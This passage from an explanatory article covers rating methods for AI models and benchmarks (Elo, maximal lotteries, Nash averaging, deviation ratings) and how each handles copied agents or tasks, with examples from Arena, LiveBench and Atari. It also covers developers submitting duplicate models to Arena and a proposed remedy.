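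A maximal lottery also uses an equilibrium, but in a game between agents. The payoff is the number of tasks on which one agent beats the other minus the number on which it loses. Copying an agent splits its equilibrium probability between it and its copies, but copying a task changes the payoffs because its result is counted again.

Copied agents don't affect an average with fixed weights, since each agent's score depends only on its own results. But they can distort ratings based on contests, such as Elo ratings, which are used to predict how often one player will beat another. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which three agents beat each other in a circle, each winning 90% of games against the next. All three have an Elo rating of 0. Adding a copy of the third agent raises the second, which usually beats it, to 63 and lowers the first to −63.

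| Method | Adding a copied agent | Adding a copied task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No effect | Can change scores |
| Elo | Can change ratings | Can change ratings |
| Maximal lotteries | The same agent or one of its copies wins | Can change the winner |
| Nash averaging | No effect on agents' scores | No effect if there is only one equilibrium |

Copied agents are a practical concern on Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that developers can benefit from submitting the same model twice. Each copy collects its own votes, so the developer has two chances at a lucky score. They estimate that this matters because the models are so closely matched. At the time, the leading model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th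 place.

Under the remedy Hays and colleagues propose, developers rank their own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their estimated scores. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the second gets lucky and scores 1,510 while the first scores 1,490, both get 1,490. The first copy can never end up above its own estimate, so the second copy gives the developer no extra chance at a high score. Submitting copies can still affect other models' estimates, but Hays and colleagues prove that the possible benefit shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models.

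According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), developers can also raise a model's rank by entering irrelevant models rather than copies.

### Two models and a prompt

Arena also has the problem of repeated tasks, because anyone can submit similar prompts many times. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that protecting against copied agents alone is not enough. They describe the evaluation as a game with three players. Two choose language models and try to give the better answer, while the third chooses a prompt and earns more when the answers differ in quality. The third player earns nothing for a prompt that every model fails, so an impossible task no longer gets all the weight.

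Games with three players can have many unrelated equilibria, and the usual rule for choosing among them, maximizing entropy, depends on how many copies of each option there are. With one copy of option X and nine of option Y, the most even mix gives the copies of Y 90% of the weight in total. Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with a version that takes similarity into account, much as Leinster and Cobbold's measure of diversity does for species. If X and Y are unrelated, maximizing this version gives half the weight to X and half to the copies of Y together. They calculate similarity from the results, so two prompts are similar if they give similar payoffs whichever models the other players choose. Someone still has to set how quickly similarity falls as the payoffs diverge.

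To test this, the researchers compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added up to 500 redundant copies of prompts on which Gemini did badly. After 250 copies, Gemini's Elo rank had dropped considerably, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings. The equilibrium rankings were not guaranteed to stay the same when near-copies were added, but they changed only gradually. Because Gemini was both the judge and the top-ranked model, Liu and colleagues warn against reading the rankings as an objective assessment of the models.

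They also simulated developers who keep adding models with the highest possible rating. The models specialised in the skill most common among the prompts when rated by Elo, but improved across skills when rated by equilibrium ratings.

### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose a single equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared plan tells all the players what to choose, and no player would gain on average by ignoring it and always making the same choice instead. An agent's rating is the change in a player's payoff from always choosing that agent:

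deviation rating of an agent = payoff from always choosing it − payoff from following the plan

The rating can't be above 0. To find it, one chooses the plan that minimizes the largest of these gains across all players and choices. One then fixes the gains that can't go any lower and repeats the procedure for the rest. Several plans may remain, but they all give the same ratings. A copy only repeats a gain already on the list, so it can't change the largest gain.

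This repairs the example with agent D. In the two-player game, D's rating is fixed at 0 in the first round. The next round makes the better of A and B score as low as possible, which restores the weights 1/3, 0 and 2/3. A and B are then both rated 0.383 below D, however many times chess is listed. Marris and colleagues describe Nash averaging as a special case of their method for two-player zero-sum games, but the two methods disagree about A and B here because the game has more than one equilibrium.

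Deviation ratings exist for games with any number of players, whether or not the players' interests are directly opposed. They are unique and can be computed in polynomial time. An agent that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. Adding an option whose payoffs are a weighted average of those of existing options doesn't change the existing options' ratings. An evaluator could therefore add a merged domain of language and navigation without changing the other ratings, provided that the two original domains stay. Replacing the originals with the merged domain can still change the ratings, as in Nash averaging.

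Nor does copy invariance determine which game to use. For language models, Marris and colleagues prefer three players, two who choose models and one who chooses a task. Each model player's payoff is their model's score minus the other's, and the task player's payoff is the size of the difference. For A and B, the resulting plan has two parts:

- 44% of the time, the task is chess and the model players choose different agents, each getting A half the time.
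- 56% of the time, the task is language and both choose B.

A player who always chose A would gain 0.6 in the 22% of cases where the plan gives them B on chess, and lose 0.4 in the 56% of cases with language, so A's rating is −0.089. A player who always chose B would lose 0.6 in the 22% of cases where the plan gives them A, so B's rating is −0.133. A therefore rates higher than B in this game, although the two agents tie in the game between agents and tasks. Adding exact copies of chess changes neither result.

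Marris and colleagues applied the three-player version to results from August 2024 on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks for language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place. Each had its own strengths, such as writing code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. They think the tie matches how people read such results, since ranking models with different strengths requires further assumptions about what matters. A four-way tie is less helpful to someone who has to choose one model.

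They also returned to the Atari games with 20 agents, including programs much stronger than those of 2018. Humans ranked 18th in a plain average but seventh in the three-player game, ahead of many programs with higher averages, because they did relatively well on games that most programs found difficult. Three newer programs tied for first place.
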